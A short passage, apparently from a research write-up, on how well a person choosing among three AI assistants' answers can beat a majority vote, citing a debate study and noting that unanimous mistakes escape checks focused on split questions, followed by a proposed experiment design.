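A person choosing among the answers would have to be right on more than 80% of the split questions to do better than the vote. Khan and colleagues' human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, but they had verified quotations and two debaters arguing directly against each other.

Choosing well can't fix the 104 unanimous mistakes, which are more than two-thirds of the total. To catch one, the person would have to check an answer that none of the assistants had questioned. If they have time for only a few checks, they should start with the split questions, where each check is more likely to find a mistake, but they will miss most of the mistakes if they check only those.

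To measure what people do, researchers could give everyone the same questions and source documents, then show some people one assistant's answer and others three. They would need to include questions that all three assistants got wrong, and record who opened the source and what each person finally answered. Comparing those final answers with a majority vote of the three assistants would show whether reading the three answers had helped.
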